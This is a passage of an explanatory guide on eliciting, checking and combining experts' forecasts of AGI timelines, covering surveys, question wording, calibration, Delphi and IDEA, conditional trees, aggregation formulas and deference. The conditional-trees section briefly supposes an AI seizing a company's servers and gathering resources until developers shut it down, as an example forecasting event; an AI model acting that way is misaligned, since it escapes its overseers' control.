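In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the risks of superintelligence. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admitted that its sample was not representative. It had approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. It had filmed 22 interviews but released only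 twelve so far. A client who finds experts through friends will have similar problems, and should record who declined as well as who took part.

AI Impacts avoids relying on contacts by inviting everyone it can find who published in any of six leading AI venues in a given year. The newest edition of its survey received 2,052 replies, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. But about nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This makes bias from the traits they could observe less likely, but the timelines of people who didn't reply are still unknown.

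Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents whose undergraduate degree was from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a North American degree. But researchers who published in the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to the rest, so adding them doesn't explain why that year's forecast was thirteen years earlier than the previous survey's.

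A client who interviews only five or six experts can't get a representative sample, so they should choose experts who have different reasons for their views. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. A client would learn more by interviewing one person from each of these groups than two people near the median.

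### How wording changes the date

Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Yet in 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, and 56 in the newest edition, from December 2024, with HLMI at 2042 and full automation at 2098.

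Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to choose a later date for all jobs. It isn't obvious which answer is better. Thinking about hard cases may correct a careless first guess, or it may make people dwell too much on one obstacle.

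Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked a random half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would exist within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those given fixed years, although a person with one settled distribution in mind would give matching answers to both. Because the researchers assigned the two forms at random, the difference almost certainly comes from how they asked the question.

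Another way to get a date is to ask people how far AI has come towards human level in their own area since they started working in it, and then assume that progress continues at the same rate. These are the results of all the methods in 2023:

| What the researchers asked about | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, with fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own area, continued at the same rate | 19 (median projection, one area only) |
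| HLMI, both forms combined | 24 |
| HLMI, with fixed years | 34 |
| Full automation of labour, both forms combined | 93 |

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysing a survey also requires judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and in combining the curves. Suppose somebody gives full automation a 2% chance within 10 years, 5% within 20 and 20% within 50. They haven't said when the chance will reach 50%, so that date depends entirely on the shape of the curve. A client can avoid this by asking experts directly when they think the chance will reach 50%.

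### How the milestone forecasts have fared

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, which researchers can check sooner. Its 2023 survey covered 39 of them, with about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year. Respondents gave 33 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, including folding laundry and building a payment-processing website from scratch.

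Some of researchers' milestone forecasts were clearly too late, like the one for simple Python code, but researchers haven't always been too cautious. Respondents in the later surveys expected 15 of the 18 tasks repeated from the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

Answers about milestones also moved much less than answers about HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11. The average change was one year, compared with thirteen years for the HLMI forecast. Nearer dates have less room to move, but a client who hears that an expert's AGI date has changed a lot should still ask which nearer forecasts changed with it.

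AI Impacts kept the old tasks in its survey whether or not AI could already do them. A client could deliberately ask an expert when AI will be able to do one or two things it can already do. If the expert says they are still years away, either the expert hasn't kept up or the client and the expert are using different definitions, and the client should find out which before going further.

### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

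In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The other scenarios were moderate and slow progress. The average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

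The report included the survey questions in an appendix, where a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed a problem. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although only the second thinks rapid progress has a real chance.

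The words "best match" caused a separate problem. Panelists had to choose the closest of three scenarios, even if none was accurate. If AI in 2030 falls short of the slow scenario, "slow" will still be the best match. The critic thought AI was quite likely to fall short, because the slow scenario already had it doing much of the work of research assistants, software engineers and novelists. The critic wanted an option for even slower progress.

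A defender of the survey, who didn't work for the institute, had understood the slow scenario as AI doing only some of the tasks in these jobs. He added that the experts hadn't put most of their weight on "slow", so it can't have seemed far too fast to them. The critic replied that one could defend the question this way whatever the experts answered. If they had given "slow" 95%, a defender could have said that they had seen through the wording. The critic was right, because the answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another. This is why AI Impacts gives different versions to different people.

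The defender agreed that the question could have been better and that the report's summary was slightly inaccurate, though he didn't think this was a big issue. An employee of the institute had told the critic to take the 23% as a probability and change their own forecast accordingly. The employee had answered the question himself as a forecaster and still misunderstood it, which he said suggested that it was too confusing to be useful. He largely withdrew his advice, but he still thought the survey suggested that the critic, who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, was far out of line with the experts.

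The critic accepted that this might be true and admitted not knowing how to calibrate such tiny probabilities. The dispute also made the critic doubt the AI Impacts surveys, which they had been citing in arguments about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and online summary to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. In spring 2026 the institute also asked panelists when a rapid scenario would arrive, a question much closer to what most readers want to know.

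The critic learned most from the short explanations that some panelists gave. One expected moderate progress because METR's trend implied that by 2030 AI would be doing software tasks that take weeks or months. The critic didn't think the trend was evidence about AGI at all, so the explanation showed where they disagreed. Another panelist thought existing technology could already achieve most of the moderate scenario. The critic couldn't tell whether this person had read the scenario differently or believed something the critic didn't find credible, but an interviewer could have asked. The critic thought long, open-ended interviews would provide the most valuable evidence, though they might cost too much to do on a large scale.

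### Ranges that are too narrow

People can understand a question and still be too sure of their answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (November 2024) invited readers to answer roughly thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, for which readers had to give a probability. For the rest, they had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. He offered to email them every January until 2030 to remind them of their predictions and tell them how they were doing.

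One question asked readers for a 90% confidence range for the percentage of other participants in a widely recognised competitive programming contest that the best AI system would beat. Readers could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving 0% to 100%. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that no possible result fell within more than half of the ranges, whereas about nine in ten would have contained the result if readers had been well calibrated. Carlini could therefore tell, more than two years before the question resolved, that his readers as a group were overconfident.

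He found the same overconfidence on every question, among both people who thought AGI was about to make everyone unemployed and people who thought language models were a fad. His readers chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Some may also have given narrow ranges because 0% to 100% seems like a useless answer. But an interviewer should assume that an expert's first range is too narrow, and ask for the earliest and latest years separately instead of asking for a date and a margin of error.

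Carlini also usefully advises making claims that can be tested. He complains that people with strong opinions say things like "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute, when they could instead predict that AI will never do something specific, such as beat a human at Go. Similarly, it is much easier to test whether AI can pass a particular university's qualifying exam for doctoral students than whether it is "as smart as PhDs". When an expert makes a vague claim about AGI, the interviewer can ask for a specific test of it.

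### Delphi and IDEA

A client who can reach several experts at once might want them to learn from each other. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to do this, because people defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s partly to prevent such deference. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. An organiser then shows everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers privately. The organiser usually repeats the process once or twice.

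A recent study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used the method to assess the dangers of AI. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries and covered 24 kinds of risk, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes three rounds of anonymous ratings in late 2025, with experts seeing their peers' reasoning between rounds. The experts still didn't agree on everything. When they named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

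The IDEA procedure adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the first two.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's answers, usually without names, and talk about why they differ, with a facilitator who makes sure that they all understand the question in the same way.
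3. Estimate: each expert privately answers again. Nobody has to agree with the group.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, often a simple average.

The discussion is most useful for finding misunderstandings. Suppose four experts say AI will be able to do most remote jobs by about 2032, and a fifth says 2055. If the fifth was including jobs that require legal responsibility for other people, a few minutes of discussion will reveal this, and the facilitator can settle the definition before the second estimate. The fifth may also know about a real obstacle, and the other four may give later dates once they hear about it.

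These procedures won't correct a mistake that the whole group shares. If four of the experts rely on the same chart, the fifth may move towards them without learning anything new, and the narrower range of answers will make the group look more certain than it should. The client should therefore keep the first round of answers. AI researchers often know each other's arguments, so they may recognise who gave an answer even when the names are removed.

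### Questions that would change an expert's mind

Experts with different timelines often expect much the same from the next two years, so scoring their forecasts for that period won't show who is right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find questions that would help. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in population to below 5,000, and then named events that would change this estimate a lot if they happened.

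Each event had to be plausible, meaning at least 10% likely, either on its own or given an earlier event. For example, an expert might think AI is unlikely to seize control of a company's servers by 2040, but quite likely to do so if developers have already had to shut down an AI that was gathering resources for itself. Placing the later event below the earlier one gives a branching diagram, called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen.

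McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. In a simplified example, suppose a forecaster gives some outcome a 10% chance and thinks a warning event is 20% likely. If the event happens, they will raise their estimate to 30%, and if not, they will lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The estimate has a 20% chance of moving by 20 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving by 5, so the average change is 8 points.

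An event that would change the forecast more can be less informative if it is unlikely. If an event would raise the forecast to 80% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the average change is just 1.4 points, because the event will almost certainly not happen and its absence would barely change the forecast. The researchers also compared each score with the maximum possible, which would come from a question that revealed the outcome itself. In this example, that question would move the forecast to 100% with a probability of 0.1 and to 0% with a probability of 0.9, an average change of 18 points. The 20% event therefore provides 44% of the maximum, and the 1% event about 8%.

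The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't significant. Even the best interview question, about whether AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective, scored only 6.3% of the maximum. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

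The comparison with forecasting sites was uneven because people there choose questions that interest them for other reasons. The scores also came from only eight superforecasters, who had to judge small probabilities of events decades away, often very quickly. All of them were relatively sceptical about AI risk, while all the experts were very worried. The superforecasters cared more about visible harm from AI, while the experts also valued questions about whether AI would share human goals, so a question that would change one person's mind may not change another's. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasters will change their minds as they predicted, because the earliest questions resolve in 2030.

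The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, a workload that a client with a few experts could manage. To use the method for timelines, the client would ask what events in the next year or two would change the expert's probability that AGI arrives by, say, 2035.

### An interview about one capability

Suppose that in November 2026 a client wants to know when AI will be able to do machine-learning research on its own, and has arranged to interview a researcher who evaluates AI systems. The researcher and her answers are invented.

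The client and the researcher start with the definition. The client proposes "AI that can write a good research paper". The researcher asks whether a person may choose the topic, how much computing power the AI can use, and who decides if the paper is good. They settle on an AI system that receives a one-page description of an open problem and $10,000 of computing power, and produces a paper without further help. For at least half of the problems, three specialists who don't know who wrote the paper must judge it good enough for a leading conference. The client will date the system from its first public demonstration, since an outsider couldn't check an earlier date.

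Next, before mentioning anyone else's estimate, the client asks the researcher to write down her independent impression. This is what she would believe based on her own assessment of the evidence, setting aside what other people think. She gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2036.

The client then rephrases the question, as Grace and colleagues did, and asks for the probability by the end of 2031. The expert says 50%. This contradicts her first answer, which put the chance at 50% by 2029 and higher by 2031. She had reached 2029 by extending a trend, but when she thought about 2031 she remembered how long it takes to check whether a result is really new. After considering both, she moves her 50% year to 2030.

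To test the late end of her range, the client asks her to imagine that 2036 has passed and no such system exists. She quickly thinks of two explanations. Governments might have restricted AI that does research without supervision, or a war might have cut off the supply of chips. She had not considered either, and now thinks there is a 20% chance that the system will arrive after 2036 or never. She moves her 90% year to 2045.

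| | First answer | After the client's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2027 | 2027 |
| 50% year | 2029 | 2030 |
| 90% year | 2036 | 2045 |

Her median has moved by only a year, but the range between her 10% and 90% years has doubled from 9 years to 18. The client asks what her reasons are and which matters most. She mentions the growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete, and trials in which AI systems repeated the experiments in published papers. The trials matter more to her. Without them, her median would be 2034.

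The client can now look for evidence that would change the expert's mind. The expert suggests testing whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system working alone can reproduce the main results of newly published papers at least half the time. She gives this a 40% chance. If it happens, she would raise her probability of the full capability by 2030 from 50% to 70%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 45%. The client points out that these answers are inconsistent, because 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%, not 50%. She decides that a failure should lower her probability further than she had said, and changes the 45% to about 37%.

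On average, this test would move her forecast by 16 points. The client also asks about a popular coding benchmark that the expert thinks AI is 90% likely to pass next year. Passing would raise her forecast from 50% to only 51%, and failing would lower it to 41%, for an average change of 1.8 points. The client should follow the reproduction test and pay little attention to the benchmark, even though the benchmark will probably get more news coverage.

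Finally, the client asks the expert where her evidence came from and who else has it. The software chart is public. She hasn't seen the data from the trials, but heard about them from two colleagues, one of whom the client plans to interview next week. The client also asks for her all-things-considered view, which gives weight to other people's opinions as well as her own. Most of her colleagues expect the capability sooner than she does, so she moves her 50% year earlier, to 2029. The client writes down both years and the two colleagues' names. If the colleague interviewed next week also says 2029, the client should ask what year that person would give without the trials.

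## How should several experts' answers be combined, and when should one defer?

Suppose the client asks three experts how likely it is that AI will be able to do machine-learning research on its own by the end of 2028, and they answer 5%, 20% and 60%. The client needs one probability to plan with, and must also decide whether to count their own opinion.

### Three averages

The median is the middle answer, 20%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, 28.3%. The geometric mean of odds requires converting each forecast to odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The three forecasts become odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197, and the cube root of that is 0.270, which converts back to a probability of 0.270 ÷ 1.270 = 21.3%.

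The three methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers:

| Forecasts | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 60% | 20% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 20% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| 5%, 20%, 95% | 20% | 40% | 38.6% |

If the most sceptical expert's probability drops from 5% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than two-thirds. That is sensible if the expert has strong evidence, as anyone who says 0.1% should. But people also give such numbers carelessly. The critic of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, for example, gave a probability well under 1 in 1,000 without knowing how to calibrate it. In a small group, one such answer can largely determine the geometric mean.

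The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean of probabilities against the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. If one expert has the right picture and the client has no idea which, the client should weight their forecasts equally, which gives the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose AGI must arrive in one of three periods, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Each period should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. One reader suggested scaling the results up to total 100%, but then the probability of AGI in the first period would depend on whether the client had also asked about the other periods.

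Another reader of the post objected with a lottery example. If nine people say a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Someone replied with an example in which the tenth person is better informed. Nine people guess from the length of a genetic sequence that the chance of catching a virus containing it is 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Both examples have the same numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

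On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122 (lower is better). All three gave recent forecasts more weight. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so using fresh forecasts mattered more than the choice of formula. Most of those questions had dozens of forecasters, but when a client consults only three experts, one careless answer can shift the result much more. People who disagree about AGI also often disagree about underlying assumptions, such as whether success on tests will carry over to real work. This favours the arithmetic mean, which keeps each set of assumptions represented in the combined forecast.

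Whichever formula the client chooses, they should combine the experts' probabilities for each date, not the dates. If three experts' median years are 2030, 2036 and "never", there is no average year, but the client can still average the three probabilities of AGI by 2036. The client should report more than one point on the combined curve. For example, Adamczewski suggests summarising the AI Impacts survey by saying that researchers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103.

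### Extremising

Sometimes the best combined forecast is more confident than the average. Extremising means pushing the average towards 0% or 100%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the client's pooled odds of 0.270 become 0.140, and the probability falls from 21.3% to 12.3%.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) explains the reason with a coin that lands heads some unknown fraction of the time, with every fraction equally likely. Two people each see a different flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Together they have seen two heads, which makes the chance 3/4, but any average of their forecasts is still 2/3. In odds, the correct answer moves from 2:1 to 3:1, which is the same as raising 2 to the power of about 1.6.

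If both people had watched the same flip, the answer would stay at 2/3, so extremising is justified only when the experts have separate evidence. Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that medical tests raise the same problem. If 0.1% of people have a disease and a positive result is ten times as likely for people who have it, one positive test raises the probability to about 1%. A second, independent positive test would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test goes wrong whenever the first does, the probability stays at about 1%.

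AI experts often rely on the same evidence. Most have seen METR's chart and the same benchmark scores, and many have read Cotra's report. An evaluator who has tested unreleased models and an economist with data on how firms use AI have more separate evidence, so there is a better case for extremising their combined forecast. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because the members know a lot and share it with each other. In the model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), when a group's members have unequal amounts of information, extremising improves their combined forecast more often than not, but sometimes makes it worse.

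Raising the odds to a power poses a further difficulty with AGI because it pushes the forecast away from 50%, when the forecast should move away from whatever the experts believed before they saw their separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts each end up at 25%. Their combined evidence should lower the forecast to 10% if both started at 50%, but raise it to 50% if both started at 10%.

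The same applies to the client's three experts. If they all started at 50%, extremising with a power of 1.5 gives 12.3%, but if they started at 10%, it gives about 30%. Nobody knows the right starting point for a technology that has never existed, so a client who extremises an AGI forecast may push it in the wrong direction.

### Cooke's test questions

So far each expert has counted equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model (1991) instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Calleo (2026) describes the procedure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The analyst asks the experts about quantities whose true values the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each of these "seed" questions, an expert usually gives three values that, in the expert's view, the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

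Suppose an expert answers twenty seed questions. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value should fall below the 5% value, nine between that and the median, nine between the median and the 95% value, and one above the 95% value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored did. An expert whose counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores about 0.97. An expert whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006.

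The analyst multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and the product determines the expert's weight. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first would get about 80 times as much weight. The analyst can also drop everyone below whichever cut-off gives the combined forecast the best score.

The method works best when there are questions about the past that closely resemble the ones about the future. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts how food prices would change under different forms of Brexit, and took its seed questions from past changes in food prices. For AGI, it is hard to find relevant questions that experts can't already answer. A specialist remembers last year's benchmark results, and one who doesn't may be the wrong person to ask. An evaluator with unpublished test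 results could base seed questions on them, but most clients have no such results. The client could also ask about next year's results and wait to score the answers, but those scores would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

The answers to questions about AI progress also tend to share a common cause, so if models improve unexpectedly fast, a forecaster can be wrong about five benchmarks at once. Calleo shows that Cooke's score treats such errors as independent, which makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions gave as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seed questions can give more information than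 about 15 independent ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested how many seed questions Cooke's method needs, though its experts were AI models answering a standard test of knowledge. With five seed questions per subject, Cooke's weights gave 85.85% accuracy, worse than the 86.52% from another weighting scheme. With fifty, Cooke's weights did better, at 87.42% against 86.78%. An AI researcher is unlikely to answer fifty questions before an interview, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) lists the demand on experts' time as a major drawback of adding questions.

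Supporters can cite studies in which the method did better than equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and a colleague judged the results with the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same seed questions. An expert who was lucky on those questions would get a high weight and then make the method look good. According to Calleo, other critics say the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst picks. They also say the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so an expert may not get the best score by stating their real beliefs. With so few suitable seed questions about AI, equal weights are usually easier to defend.

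### Ten experts who think alike

A group of experts provides less information when their errors are correlated, as does a set of test questions. If n experts are equally reliable and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, together they provide as much information as n/(1+(n−1)r) independent experts. With r = 0.6, ten experts provide as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent experts.

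The formula follows from the way independent errors partly cancel in an average while shared errors remain, however many people the client asks.

| Experts | Independent experts they equal if r = 0 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Suppose each expert's date for AGI is typically wrong by ten years. The average of ten experts' dates would be wrong by about three years if their errors were independent, but by eight if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Two experts whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, which is more than a hundred experts at 0.6. After the first few interviews, the client would therefore learn more from one person with a different background than from ten more people who know the first few.

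Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AGI, since that would require knowing the errors. Agreement alone doesn't prove that r is high, because people also agree when they have all read clear evidence correctly. But nearly everyone in the Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI on the same four questions, which suggests that errors about AI progress are strongly correlated.

### Whom people say they defer to

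In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey on whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same names on top.

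Clarke also grouped people with closely related views, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one cluster and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. McCaffary's *AI timelines deference*, which accompanies the data analysis, explains that they were grouped because some had written a report together and others had repeatedly expressed similar views in public. The errors of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano were probably highly correlated, though a respondent who named all three may have thought of this as consulting three people.

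Neither Branwen nor Shulman was among the leading names. The survey may understate Shulman's influence, because it recorded only the people respondents deferred to directly. Cotra credited Shulman with some of the ideas that moved her timeline, so people who deferred to her were also partly deferring to him. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names were likewise deferring to people in one of the main clusters.

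Anyone could answer the survey, so it may not represent even the users of these two forums. It was also run just before ChatGPT came out, and it didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person. The most doubtful result is the large number who said they relied on themselves. Clarke had expected fewer, and thought people might like to claim a view of their own "because it's cool". A reader suggested that the survey really measured whom people claim to defer to. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view but mostly had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs absorbed from the people around them.

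### Epoch's weights

Researchers at Epoch AI had to combine published forecasts, much as the client must combine experts' answers. For *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), eight staff members weighted each of five models by how likely its assumptions were to be roughly right, and each of five judgement-based forecasts by how likely it was to be well calibrated.

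| Forecast | Chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2050 | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors, based on how long people have tried to build AGI without success | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Past jumps to faster economic growth | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Copying a human brain in software | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
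| Counting the insights AI still needs | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| *Judgements* | | | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |

Epoch AI combined the models with a weighted arithmetic mean, because each starts from different assumptions and the client can treat them as rival accounts, one of which might be right. It combined the forecasters' judgements with the geometric mean of odds, because the forecasters had already considered many kinds of evidence. The combined models gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089, while the combined judgements gave 57% and a median of 2045.

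The choice of weights mattered much more for the models than for the judgements. A simple average using each staff member's own weights gives 16% to 41% by 2050 for the models, but 54% to 59% for the judgements. The judgements may be close together because the forecasters had read each other, rather than because they are more reliable. One reader of the literature review wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, and assumed that the Metaculus figure already incorporated some of the others. Cotra also appears twice, and her personal forecast builds on her model. Epoch AI noticed that staff who trusted one tended to trust the other.

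A reader compared Epoch's weights with Clarke's survey and pointed out that Epoch gave more weight to Samotsvety and Metaculus, and less to Cotra. The two groups had followed the same debate but chose different people to trust, and neither can check its choice until AGI arrives.

### One opinion counted several times

The post that advertised Clarke's survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warns that people may treat each other's timelines as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people. Suppose, for example, that Ana has studied AI closely and gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, while Ben and Chloe would each say 10% on their own. Ben respects Ana, so he moves halfway towards her, to 30%. Chloe then hears 50% from Ana and 30% from Ben, averages these with her own 10%, and also gets 30%.

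| | Independent impression | What they tell the client |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% |
| Chloe | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 23% | 37% |

The client hears 50%, 30% and 30%, and averages them to 37%. Ana's opinion makes up two-thirds of that average instead of one-third, because it counts directly, through Ben, and through Chloe, who heard it from both Ana and Ben. The three also seem to agree much more than they do. If Ana later hears that two colleagues are at 30%, she may take it as partial support for her early date, although both would have said 10% if they hadn't heard her view.

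If the client asks for independent impressions, the answers are 50%, 10% and 10%, which average 23%. The client may still want to give Ana more weight because she knows more, but then the client chooses the extra weight and applies it only once. Ben and Chloe can keep using 30% for their own plans, as long as they tell other people which number is their independent impression.

One commenter on the post saw the same thing happen in 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. They said they had heard this from smart people they trusted. The commenter asked a couple of those people and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him would have been a good decision, but the dozen repetitions of his opinion were not additional evidence for it.

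The post suggests ways for speakers to make their deference clear. A speaker can say, for example, that they simply follow Cotra, who has apparently thought about the question more than anyone else. Or they can say that they put their own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, got a median of 2030, and aren't sure that the model's assumptions are right. In a similarly brief answer, an experienced forecaster commenting on *Broad timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that deferring to other experts wouldn't make these dates much later.

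Independent impressions reduce double counting but can't eliminate it, because people are supposed to include arguments they have heard from others if they find them convincing. Another reader of the post objected that people often misjudge what convinced them. Someone hears that AGI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason, and thinks the reason persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. They may also never have heard the counterarguments. The client should therefore ask what evidence each impression rests on, as in the interview about machine-learning research, and treat two impressions that rest on the same evidence as little more than one.

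### The case for deferring

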